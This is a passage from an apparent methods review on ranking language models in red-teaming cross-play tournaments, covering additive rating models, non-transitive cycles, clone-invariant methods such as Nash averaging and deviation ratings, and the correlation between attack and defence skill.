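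The evidence that model family matters is weaker. Pahwa and colleagues argue that models from the same family make related errors, so a reviewer is least likely to catch weaknesses written by models from its own family. Their matrix can't test this because every entrant had the same base model. In Jain and colleagues' matrix, when a model attacked a copy of itself, its odds of success were about 1.7 times as high as the additive model predicts. But that estimate comes from three models, and its 95% interval runs from just above 1 to about 2.7 even if every battle was independent. In Henniger and Poesia's puzzle duels, whether the two models shared a developer made almost no difference.

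Reciprocity could help distinguish these causes. If two related models share blind spots, each should break the other unusually often, which would make reciprocity positive. Tuning an attack to one defender doesn't help that defender when the roles are swapped, so it should produce pair effects in one direction only. Testing this would require a round robin with several models from each developer and enough attempts to measure both cells of every pair.

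## When do matchups form cycles, and do cycles spoil a ranking?

Pair effects can make a cross-play matrix non-transitive, but researchers use that word for two different problems. In a *rank reversal*, one attacker does better than another against one defender and worse against a second, so a ranking of attackers depends on the target. In a *cycle*, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when both models in each pair attack each other and the one that breaks the other more often wins. No overall ranking can then agree with all three head-to-head results.

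Either problem can occur without the other. In Amazon's third tournament, Attacker 3 did better than Attacker 4 against Defender 1 and worse against Defender 4, but no cycle could form because no team both attacked and defended.

### Why the additive model allows neither

In the additive model, the defender's skill cancels out when we compare two attackers, i and k. The gap between their logits is a(i) − a(k) against every defender, so their order is the same against all of them.

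For cycles, let the margin m(i,j) be the logit of i's success rate against j minus the logit of j's success rate against i. Under the additive model, this margin is t(i) − t(j), where t is a model's total skill (attack plus defence). For any three models,

m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A) = [t(A) − t(B)] + [t(B) − t(C)] + [t(C) − t(A)] = 0.

In a cycle all three margins would be positive, so they could not add up to zero.

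### Building a cycle

In the four-model example, A, B and C have the same total skill and tie with one another. Suppose A has an extra logit when it attacks B, B when it attacks C, and C when it attacks A. Those three success rates rise to .88, .50 and .73, and the other cells stay the same:

| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .88 | .50 | .88 |
| B | .73 | – | .50 | .73 |
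| C | .73 | .27 | – | .50 |
| D | .27 | .12 | .05 | – |

A now beats B (88% against 73%), B beats C (50% against 27%), and C beats A (73% against 50%), each by one logit.

This table has a cycle but no rank reversals. For example, A breaks each defender it shares with B at least as often as B does. The attackers still rank A, B, C, D by average success rate (.75, .65, .50 and .15), and the defenders still rank C, B, A, D by average rate conceded (.35, .42, .58 and .70). A is still the best choice for red teaming. The cycle spoils only the head-to-head order, in which A, B and C tie for first, ahead of D.

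A least-squares fit of attack and defence ratings to the new logits leaves the gaps between A, B and C unchanged in both roles. The remaining pair effects are +0.5 in the three raised cells and −0.5 in the three cells with the roles swapped, so reciprocity among these models is −1.

One extra logit was enough because the three models were tied. If A had 1.5 logits more total skill, it would still beat C, and there would be no cycle. Cycles are therefore most likely among models close in total skill, which are also the hardest to rank for other reasons.

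### The transitive part, the cyclic part and the curl

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits a table of contests into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. The method starts from a table in which the entry for i against j is the negative of the entry for j against i. The logit of the win probability in chess has this property, as does the two-legged margin in a cross-play matrix.

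Each model's rating is its average margin, counting its margin against itself as zero. In the example above, A, B and C each have a rating of 0.75 and D has −2.25. The differences between ratings form the *transitive part*, which puts A, B and C level and three logits ahead of D. Subtracting it from the margins leaves the *cyclic part*, which is one logit from A to B, B to C and C to A, and zero in D's matchups. Mathematicians call this split the Hodge decomposition.

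The *curl* of a trio is the sum m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A), which is 3 in the example. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a table of win probabilities if and only if every trio has a curl of zero.

With three models and no self-attacks, the matrix has six cells and the additive model has five free parameters, so the curl is the only available check on the additive model. In the matrix from Jain and colleagues, the curl from Opus to GPT-5.4 to Gemini and back is about 0.5 logits, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the battles were independent, so those six cells give no evidence against the additive model.

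Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, summarise the split in one number:

(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part),

where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They call a table predominantly transitive if the result is below 1. The example scores 0.41, even though its top three models form a cycle, because D's heavy losses make the transitive part large. A low score for a whole table can therefore hide a cycle at the top, where the order usually matters most.

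### The version for attackers and defenders

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a version for agents and tasks, which suits a cross-play matrix better because it keeps the two roles separate. It treats every row and column as a separate player. Attackers play defenders, and the entry for two attackers is the difference between their average scores.

A trio can then consist of two attackers and one defender. Its curl is, up to sign, the gap between the attackers' average scores minus the gap between their scores against that defender. If the curl is zero for every trio, the average scores determine the whole table. Otherwise, the "cyclic part" is the table of residuals from the additive fit. Splitting it into patterns is the same as the singular value decomposition used to look for shared pair effects.

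Amazon's table has a substantial cyclic part in this sense even though no cycle of models was possible, so the name can mislead. The curl can be nonzero even without a rank reversal, because one attacker may lead another against every defender, but by different amounts.

An empty diagonal biases the averages, but a check on four cells avoids them. For two attackers i and k and two defenders j and l, the additive model implies that

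[logit(i,j) − logit(k,j)] − [logit(i,l) − logit(k,l)] = 0,

where logit(i,j) is the logit of i's success rate against j. In the table with the cycle, A leads C as an attacker by three logits against B and by two against D. The difference of one logit reveals a pair effect without using any self-attacks. This check needs four different models, so a round robin of three can't supply one.

### Multidimensional Elo

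If the cyclic part is real, adding it to the ratings should improve predictions. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo does this by giving each player a rating r and, in its simplest form, two more numbers, u and v:

logit P(i beats j) = r(i) − r(j) + u(i)v(j) − v(i)u(j).

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the extra term, as it must. If each player's u and v are the coordinates of a point, three players spaced evenly around the origin form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

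They tried the method on results for eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle. The AlphaGo version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%:

| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
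| Value version against policy version | .70 | .41 | .72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | .67 | .98 |
| Zen against value version | .60 | .42 | .55 |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. Across all eight programs, the total error (the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates) was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for the multidimensional version. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the multidimensional version had three numbers per player instead of one and was apparently scored on the same win rates used to fit it.

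### Transitive but not additive

A poor Elo fit does not prove that a table contains cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) gives a family of three-player games that shows why. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and player 1 is clearly first. But Elo ratings follow total wins when everyone plays the same schedule, so they put player 2 on top, with an average of 1.35 wins per round robin to player 1's 1.20. The curl is 2.9, almost the same as in the four-model example, which does have a cycle.

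Statisticians distinguish several strengths of transitivity. *Weak stochastic transitivity* rules out cycles by requiring that if i is at least even against j, and j against k, then i is at least even against k. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines strong stochastic transitivity as also requiring a higher-ranked player to do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, which rules out rank reversals. The additive model is stricter still, because it fixes the size of every gap. The three-player game meets only the weak condition, since player 2 does better than player 1 against player 3.

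In a milder example, the defenders have different positive item-response slopes. The table is then not additive, but the attackers rank in the same order against every defender.

Bertrand and colleagues drop the rating from multidimensional Elo and keep only the term u(i)v(j) − v(i)u(j). If every v is positive, this equals

v(i) × v(j) × [s(i) − s(j)],

where s = u/v. They interpret s as a player's strength and v as its consistency. A more consistent player wins more often against weaker opponents and loses more often against stronger ones. If the points (u,v) surround the origin, the players instead form a cycle. A full table is a sum of such terms, and at most one of them can be transitive.

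On a collection of games with a fifth of the entries hidden, this method predicted the missing results better on average than multidimensional Elo and used fewer numbers per player. On tables of pure noise, extra numbers made the predictions worse. In data from the chess site Lichess, the fit was fully transitive once it included only pairs who had played more than 80 games. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, looked less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games.

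### When the schedule changes the ranking

If a table is not additive, a single rating per player also depends on who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues prove that every such table has at least two schedules that lead to different final Elo ratings. In the four-model example, suppose the only matches are A against B and B against C. A finishes one logit above B, and B one logit above C. If the only matches are instead B against C and C against A, the order is B, C, A. Each ranking perfectly fits the results of the matches it is based on.

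They also prove that any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. Cycles therefore don't stop the calculation or produce a warning. A complete round robin with equal numbers of attempts at least treats every pair alike, which is a good reason to fill the whole matrix when pair effects are likely.

### Models that allow cycles

Several later models add matchup effects to Bradley-Terry. One is the blade-chest model, which Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) compare with their own in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*. The blade-chest model gives every player two lists of numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for vulnerability. A player has an advantage when its blade matches the opponent's chest better than the opponent's blade matches the player's chest. Ordinary sports results show only the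 net effect, but a cross-play matrix has a separate cell for each direction, so researchers can estimate the two effects separately.

Spearing and colleagues instead add an effect for each pair, but make many pairs share the same value to limit the number of free parameters. They tested the model on nine seasons of American League baseball, hiding 30% of the games. Predicting 50% for every game gives a log-loss of 0.693. Bradley-Terry averaged about 0.676, while their model averaged about 0.646 and was the best of four in every season. But they hid individual games, so the fit usually included other games between the same two teams. The test shows that some matchup effects persist within a season, but not that the model can predict a pairing it has never seen.

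Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume that a few patterns explain most of the table of logits. This *low-rank* assumption lets them estimate results for pairs who have never met. They limit the total size of the patterns and choose the limit that predicts a validation set best. They then compared the model with Bradley-Terry on two sets of professional matches:

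| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, low-rank model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft's many combinations of units allow one strategy to counter another, while tennis players can't compete at the top level with an obvious weakness. Allowing for cycles did little harm in tennis, where there were few to find.

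In Lee and Chen's fitted StarCraft model, 70% of trios violate transitivity, but fewer may be cycles. They count a trio as a violation if one player does at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker. The three-player game above meets this condition without containing a cycle, so the 70% figure is compatible with Bertrand and colleagues' conclusion that StarCraft is broadly transitive.

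*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses known features of the competitors to explain part of the cyclic component. For AI models, these features might include the developer or the kind of safety training.

### False cycles

Sampling noise creates cycles even when the additive model is true. If three models are equally good overall, each two-legged comparison is like a coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. More attempts shrink the margins but don't make a cycle less likely, because the models remain tied. Among ten equally good models, about 30 of the 120 trios would form cycles by chance.

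Noise also inflates the cyclic part, so a cyclic part larger than zero isn't evidence of cycles. Ten models have 45 margins, one for each pair. The ratings can explain nine independent combinations of these margins, and the other 36 belong to the cyclic part, so about 80% of any noise ends up there.

To allow for noise, researchers can simulate tables from the fitted additive model:

1. Fit attack and defence ratings to the real table, and add up the squared residuals, each divided by its sampling variance.
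2. Use the fitted success rates to generate a new table with the same number of attempts per cell.
3. Refit the ratings to the new table and calculate the same total.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated total is at least as large as the real one.

If 10 of 1,000 simulated tables have totals that large, the p-value is about .01. Replacing the residuals with the squared curls of all the trios would focus the test on two-legged comparisons. The simulation must also reproduce any dependence between attempts that share a scenario.

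*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test of this kind for contests with numerical scores. The simulations used 30 competitors, ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part built from two trios. The new test, which uses the residuals of the whole table, detected the cyclic part 81.8% of the time. The classical test of Kendall and Smith, which counts cyclic trios, detected it 7.8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. A version that counts trios with unusually large curls reached 49.6%.

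Singh and Davidov's test rejected the additive model in all nine NBA seasons they examined, although only narrowly in 2023–24 (p = .045). Rejection means that ratings alone don't explain the scores, which again doesn't prove a cycle. Singh and Davidov also listed 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24 as cyclical, using a rule based on which team won at least half of each pair's games. With only a few games per pair, that rule would pick up many cycles that arose by chance.

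Failing to reject transitivity doesn't establish it either, since there may be too little data to detect a cycle. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead assumes that a cycle exists and tests whether the data contradict this. For each trio and each direction of the cycle, the test adds up the evidence from the matchups whose results go against that cycle. If the smallest of these sums exceeds 4.23, the test rejects the assumption of a cycle at the 5% level, regardless of the number of players.

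Toyoda's test is for ordinary win-or-lose contests, but the same calculation works for two-legged comparisons with enough data. In the matrix from Jain and colleagues, Opus beat both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, whereas in a cycle of three it would have lost to one of them. The smaller of the two sums is about 9.4, which rules out a cycle if the battles were independent. If battles in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, that sum would fall to about 3.1, below the threshold for ruling out a cycle.

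### Cycles between language models

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, ran a larger round robin in which 11 language models debated 50 exam questions. One model defended the official answer, and the other proposed a different answer and argued for it. A judge that did not know the official answer chose the winner. Every pair debated each question twice, swapping roles, for 5,500 debates in total.

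The researchers found a few minor loops when they looked at each role separately, but only one marginal violation of transitivity after combining the roles. Loops within one role can arise even if no model is unusually strong against a particular opponent. If defending the official answer is easy enough, A wins when it defends against B, B wins when it defends against C, and C wins when it defends against A. Comparing each pair over two matches, with the roles swapped in the second, removes this effect.

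Cao and Zhao describe the combined results as over 98% transitive, apparently because they count one violation among 55 pairs. Counting it among the 165 possible trios would give a higher figure, but neither percentage accounts for noise. Each combined result rests on 100 debates, so a marginal violation could easily be due to chance. The stronger models typically won 70–90% of their debates with weaker ones, and gaps that wide make cycles unlikely, so models of similar strength would be a harder test of transitivity.

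### Non-transitive judges

The judge can also create cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare responses to the same instruction. They counted how often the judge's preferences among three responses were inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They tested four trios of models, some closely matched and some far apart:

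| Judge | Instructions with non-transitive preferences |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was about equally inconsistent for every trio, with rates not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce. One cause was position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it affected at least one of the three comparisons in over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave non-transitive preferences even when swapping the responses changed none of its choices, so position bias was not the only cause.

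For judges with less position bias, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced non-transitivity by 17–44% compared with choosing the order at random. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common.

These errors mostly averaged out over many instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models. Smaller departures from the additive model remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so under the additive model GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

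Such preferences directly affect contests in which the judge compares two models' outputs, as in a debate. A judge that decides separately whether each attack succeeded does not compare the models' outputs.

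## Can a ranking be independent of who was entered?

When every attacker plays every defender, the schedule can't affect the ranking, but the organisers' choice of entrants still can. One developer may enter three versions of the same model, or several teams may build on the same base. Entrants that behave the same or almost the same are *clones*. A ranking method is *clone-invariant* if adding an exact clone changes nobody else's rating and gives the clone the same rating as the original.

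### A clone that changes the winner

Suppose attackers X and Y each attack defenders U and V:

| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | U | V | Average | Average with a clone of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | .80 | .20 | .50 | .40 |
| Y | .30 | .60 | .45 | .50 |

X leads on averages. A second copy of V reveals nothing new about either attacker, but it puts Y ahead.

The clone changes the order because it raises the weight of V's behaviour in the average from one half to two thirds. If U has weight w, X averages .2 + .6w and Y averages .6 − .3w, so X leads when w is above 4/9 and Y leads below it. The order depends on w only because the table contains a rank reversal. If X did better than Y against both defenders, no number of clones could put Y ahead.

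Defender rankings have the same problem. V concedes .40 on average and U concedes .55, but with two clones of Y in the pool, V concedes .50 and U concedes .43, so U ranks higher. Fitting attack and defence ratings doesn't help, because in a complete table with equal numbers of attempts the ratings give the same order as the averages.

Clones also distort single Elo ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a cycle, each of which beats the next 90% of the time. All three are rated 0, but adding a second copy of the third agent lowers the first to −63 and raises the second to +63. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of distortion without a cycle. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63%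 of the time.

### Solving the matrix as a game

One way to choose the weights without counting entrants is to treat the table as a game between two people who have both seen it. One picks an attacker and wants a high success rate. The other picks a defender at the same moment and wants a low one. Someone who always picked X would soon face V every time and succeed only 20% of the time, so it is better to pick at random. If the first person picks X with probability p, the success rate is

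.3 + .5p against U, and .6 − .4p against V.

The two are equal at p = 1/3, where both are about .47. Any other p lowers one of them, so this is the highest rate the attacking side can guarantee. By the same reasoning, the defending side should pick U with probability 4/9, which holds both attackers to .47. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so this pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*. The success rate of .47 is the *value* of the game.

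If a clone of V is added, the defending side still picks U 4/9 of the time and can split the other 5/9 between V and the clone in any proportion. The value and the total weight on each behaviour stay the same.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues use the equilibrium weights to calculate ratings, a method they call *Nash averaging*. An attacker's rating is its success rate against the equilibrium mix of defenders, and a defender's rating is the success rate of the equilibrium mix of attackers against it. In the example, all four entrants have a rating of .47.

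The attackers tie because 4/9 is the weight on U at which the lead switches from one to the other. If X did better than Y against the mix, the attacking side would always pick X and the mix would not be an equilibrium. All attackers with positive weight must therefore tie for first place, as must all defenders with positive weight. If the additive model holds, neither side needs to mix, so the equilibrium pairs the best attacker with the best defender, and the ratings rank the rest by skill.

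Some tables have more than one equilibrium. In this one, three attackers face defenders G and H:

| Attacker | Against G | Against H | Nash average | Nash average with a clone of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| S | .40 | .10 | .25 | .20 |
| T | .20 | .28 | .24 | .25 |

The attacking side always picks R. G and H do equally well against R, so every mix of the two is an equilibrium, and S could have any rating from .10 to .40. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with *maximum entropy*, the one that spreads the weight most evenly, and prove that there is always exactly one. Here, G and H each get half the weight.

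But spreading weight evenly over entrants gives more weight to a behaviour that is entered twice. With a clone of H, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each of the three defenders a third, so H's behaviour gets two thirds, and T overtakes S. Balduzzi and colleagues state that Nash averaging is clone-invariant, but their proof shows only that the equilibria of the smaller table carry over to the larger one, not that the entropy rule picks the matching equilibrium. Clone invariance does hold when the original table has a single equilibrium, as in the example with X and Y.

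### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the entropy rule altogether. Suppose a referee draws an attacker and a defender from some joint distribution. An entrant's *deviation gain* is the amount its side would gain, on average, by ignoring the draw and always using that entrant. If no entrant has a positive gain, the distribution is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a looser condition than Nash equilibrium because the two sides' choices can be linked. The method then works in steps:

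1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the entrants whose gains equal that maximum.
3. Repeat for the remaining entrants until everyone has a rating.

Each step is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and are unaffected by exact clones. Adding an entrant that acts as a random mixture of existing ones doesn't change the ratings either. An entrant that does at least as well as another in every matchup never gets a lower rating.

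For a two-sided table with one equilibrium, deviation ratings equal the Nash averages minus the game's value, so X and Y both score 0. In the second example, S and T get equal deviation ratings with or without the clone.

Deviation ratings also work with more than two sides, and when one side's gain is not another's loss. Marris and colleagues used them to rate language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two sides each pick a model, and a third picks a task. The payoff for each of the first two sides is its model's lead over the other model on that task. The third side's payoff is the size of the gap, so it does better by picking tasks that separate the models. Plain averages and Elo gave almost the same ratings as each other. Deviation ratings produced a four-way tie for first place between Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each was strong on a different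 task, for example Claude on writing code and Gemini on summarising. In a red-teaming study, the third side could pick the scenario.

### Redundant prompts in a language-model ranking

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested clone invariance on a similar three-sided game with 17 models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. After 250 copies, it had dropped from first place to well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500.

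To get this result, Liu and colleagues needed a new way to choose the equilibrium. When they used ordinary entropy, the copies changed the equilibrium rankings too, so they replaced it with *affinity entropy*, which treats options with similar payoffs as partly the same option. The guarantee no longer holds for near-copies, but the rankings changed only gradually.

The experiment shows that the rankings resist manipulation, but not that they are correct. The top-ranked model was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The rankings also depended on the choice of equilibrium. Their Nash version separated all the leading models, while the one using coarse correlated equilibria had three tied for first.

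Simulations of model development also showed that ratings can influence what developers build. When each new model had to top the Elo ranking, successive models specialised in the skills most common among the initial prompts. They improved across a wider range of skills when each had to top the equilibrium ranking instead.

### Defenders as voters

Lanctot and colleagues instead propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In a cross-play matrix, each defender would rank the attackers by how often they broke it, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. Only the order within each column counts, so it makes no difference whether success rates are in percentages or logits.

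Some voting rules are vulnerable to cloned candidates, including the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it. If two defenders rank X above Y and a third ranks Y above X, X wins by two points to one. If two clones of Y then enter and every defender ranks them just below Y, Y wins by seven points to six. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that a Borda loser can always win this way if at least one voter prefers it to the winner.

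Other rules prevent this. *Ranked pairs*, for example, accepts head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Two of the three defenders still prefer X to Y however many clones enter, so X stays ahead. Lanctot and colleagues favour *maximal lotteries*, which also resists clones. It solves a game between candidates with the vote margins as payoffs.

None of these rules protects against cloned *voters*. In the first example, U votes for X and V votes for Y, so X and Y tie, but adding a clone of V makes Y win by two votes to one. When attackers are ranked by average success rate, cloned attackers already have no effect, because each attacker's average uses only its own row. For that ranking, replacing averages with voting therefore adds no protection against cloned attackers, and cloned defenders can still change the result.

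Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because they want evaluators to decide how much each task counts. Liu and colleagues reply that one-sided protection is not enough for a public leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts. In a round robin, a cloned model is both an extra candidate and an extra voter.

### What equilibrium ratings give up

Equilibrium ratings can depend on only a minority of the matchups. In Amazon's third tournament, Attacker 1 had the highest success rate against every defender, and Defender 3 held it to the lowest rate, 38.5%. The equilibrium is therefore Attacker 1 against Defender 3, and the ratings use only the matchups that involve either of them, 9 of the 25. Attacker 3 rises to second place because of its wins over Defender 3, most of which were crashes.

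Lanctot and colleagues found the same pattern on larger tables. For eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, Nash averaging put weight on four games and had four agents tied for first. After they added a human player and an agent that moved at random, a different group of four tied, and only one of the original four games still had any weight. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks, Nash averaging put nearly all the weight on the one task where GPT-4 was not first. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although every voting rule ranked GPT-4 first outright.

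The argument for this behaviour is that a capable opponent would concentrate on the other side's weak spots. This is a good argument for a company that expects such an opponent, and it also supports worst-case scoring. But worst-case scoring finds the strongest attacker for each defender separately, while Nash averaging tests all the defenders against the same mix of attackers.

Small errors can also move an equilibrium. In the matrix from Jain and colleagues, which includes self-attacks, the equilibrium is Opus attacking Opus, with 15 successes in 105 battles. Gemini ranks above GPT-5.4 as an attacker because it succeeds more often against Opus (6.7% versus 2.9%). If two more of Opus's attacks on itself had succeeded, the defending side would have switched to GPT-5.4, against which Gemini and GPT-5.4 both succeed 6.7% of the time, and Gemini would not have ranked higher.

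The jump can be large when the ratings come from two-legged comparisons. Suppose A beats B by 1.5 logits, B beats C by 1.5 logits, and A and C are level. Nash averaging rates all three at 0. If A then gains even a tiny edge over C, A gets all the weight and B's rating falls to −1.5. B now ranks below C, even though B beats C easily. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps but prove that an equilibrium calculated from a slightly wrong table is still almost unbeatable in the true one. This helps someone who wants to use the mix, but it doesn't stop the ranking from jumping. They add that smoother approximations to the equilibrium exist but are not clone-invariant.

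Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, measured how well ranking methods cope with noise. They simulated eight agents on 50 tasks, drew 10,000 noisy comparisons, and checked after each one how many pairs of agents were in the wrong order. They repeated the test with eight near-clones added, and then with real scores from 57 Atari games. These are the average shares of pairs in the wrong order:

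| Method | Simulated | Simulated, with near-clones | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.2% | 0.3% | 26.0% |
| Elo, refitted to all the data | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Nash averaging, refitted to all the data | 8.8% | 11.6% | – |
| Nash averaging, updated gradually | – | 1.0% | 10.6% |

The simulation favours averages, because each task's ranking was a random variation on one true ranking. It also cloned agents but not tasks, so it did not test the case in which averages fail. On the Atari data, the "true" ranking was the one that disagreed least with the rankings from individual games, which favours methods that compare agents game by game. The results still show that clone invariance can greatly reduce accuracy when scores are noisy.

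Ties are less clearly a fault. Marris and colleagues argue that when strong models excel at different things, there is no basis for ordering them without further assumptions. A red team could act on the tie between X and Y by using X for a third of its attacks and Y for the rest, but a tie between defenders doesn't help someone who has to buy just one.

That buyer may also know which attacks to expect, which the equilibrium does not take into account. If 90% of the attacks on a product will resemble X, U will concede 75% of them and V only 24%, so V is the better choice, but Nash averaging ranks the two equally. Balduzzi and colleagues list this loss of control among the method's limits. Duplicates can also be informative if many attackers in the pool behave alike because that kind of attack is common in practice.

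### Near-clones

Real entrants are seldom exact copies, and guarantees about exact copies may not extend to near-copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies ranked pairs and two other voting rules that resist perfect clones. With four or more candidates, all three rules can fail for near-clones, no matter how similar the clones are. But in data from Scottish elections, figure skating and small juries, the more alike two candidates were, the less often removing one of them changed the result.

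*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) instead keeps the average and adjusts its weights. Its method, designed for benchmark tasks, measures the distance between tasks and makes those close together share weight. Every task keeps some weight, and a small change in a task changes the weights only slightly. In the first example, the method could give U half the weight and V and its clone a quarter each, which would restore X's lead of .50 to .45. The evaluator has to choose the distance measure, and two reasonable choices may lead to different conclusions about which defenders are alike.

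### A new attacker is not a clone

A clone-invariant ranking can still depend on the pool. If X is the only attacker, defender V is better than defender U, because V concedes 20% and U concedes 80%. If Y is the only attacker, U is better, because U concedes 30% and V concedes 60%. Suppose a method ranks the defenders this way in both cases. Its ranking with both attackers present can't match both of these opposite rankings, so adding the second attacker must change the ranking in at least one case.

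Nash averaging also depends on who was entered. Suppose a new attacker, Z, joins X and Y and breaks U 10% of the time and V 90% of the time. The attacking side now picks X four times in seven and Z the other three, while the defending side picks U and V equally often. X and Z both score .50 and Y scores .45, so X and Y no longer tie, even though their own results haven't changed. On plain averages, U overtakes V as a defender, because U is broken 40% of the time and V 57%. Unlike a clone, Z adds new information, since it exposes a serious weakness in V that the results for X and Y had not shown.

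## Are good attackers also good defenders?

A single overall rating can replace separate attack and defence ratings only if the two skills are closely correlated across models. The correlation also matters when only one skill has been ranked, and many safety tests measure models only as defenders. If good defenders are usually good attackers too, a strong result on such a test also suggests a higher risk of misuse.

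The quantity to estimate is the correlation, across models, between attack skill a and defence skill d:

r = Σ [a(i) − ā][d(i) − d̄] / √( Σ [a(i) − ā]² × Σ [d(i) − d̄]² ),

where ā and d̄ are averages over all the models. A positive r means that good attackers tend to be good defenders. The arbitrary zero points of the two scales don't affect it, because r depends only on differences from the average.

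Psychologists call the corresponding correlation *generalized reciprocity*. In an example from Kenny, it is positive if John generally likes others and others generally like John. In a cross-play matrix, the partner effect is defence skill with the sign reversed, so generalized reciprocity is negative if good attackers are good defenders. Persuasion studies usually report how easily a model gives in, so the sign of their correlations must also be reversed.

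### The false correlation from an empty diagonal

In the four-model example, the true correlation is −0.13, so the two skills are almost unrelated. Average win rates give a very different answer if the diagonal is missing. Here, a model's defence score is the share of attacks on it that failed:

| Scores used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| True skills | −0.13 |
| Averages without self-attacks | +0.52 |
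| Averages with self-attacks | −0.16 |

The cause is the same bias that made A look like a better defender than D. The additive model gives the size of the effect. Suppose each skill averages zero over the n models, and researchers average logits instead of percentages. The opponents that model i attacks then have an average defence skill of −d(i)/(n − 1), so

i's attack score = μ + a(i) + d(i)/(n − 1),

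i's defence score = −μ + d(i) + a(i)/(n − 1).

Each score contains a fraction of the other skill. If the two skills are unrelated and vary equally, the scores still have a correlation of 2(n − 1)/[(n − 1)² + 1]:

| Models | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False correlation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Fitted attack and defence ratings avoid this bias, but noise still has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In a least-squares fit to n models with equally noisy cells, the errors in a model's two ratings have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten models.

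Another solution is what Kenny calls a block design, which divides the models into two halves and pairs each model with every model in the other half. All the models in one half then face the same opponents, both as attackers and as defenders, so plain averages are fair within each half and researchers can calculate the correlation there. Ten models need 50 cells instead of 90, but the design doesn't directly compare models in different halves.

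### Noise and small pools

Random error in the ratings usually pulls a correlation towards zero. If the errors in the two roles are independent,

observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of a × reliability of d),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that reflects real differences between models. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32.

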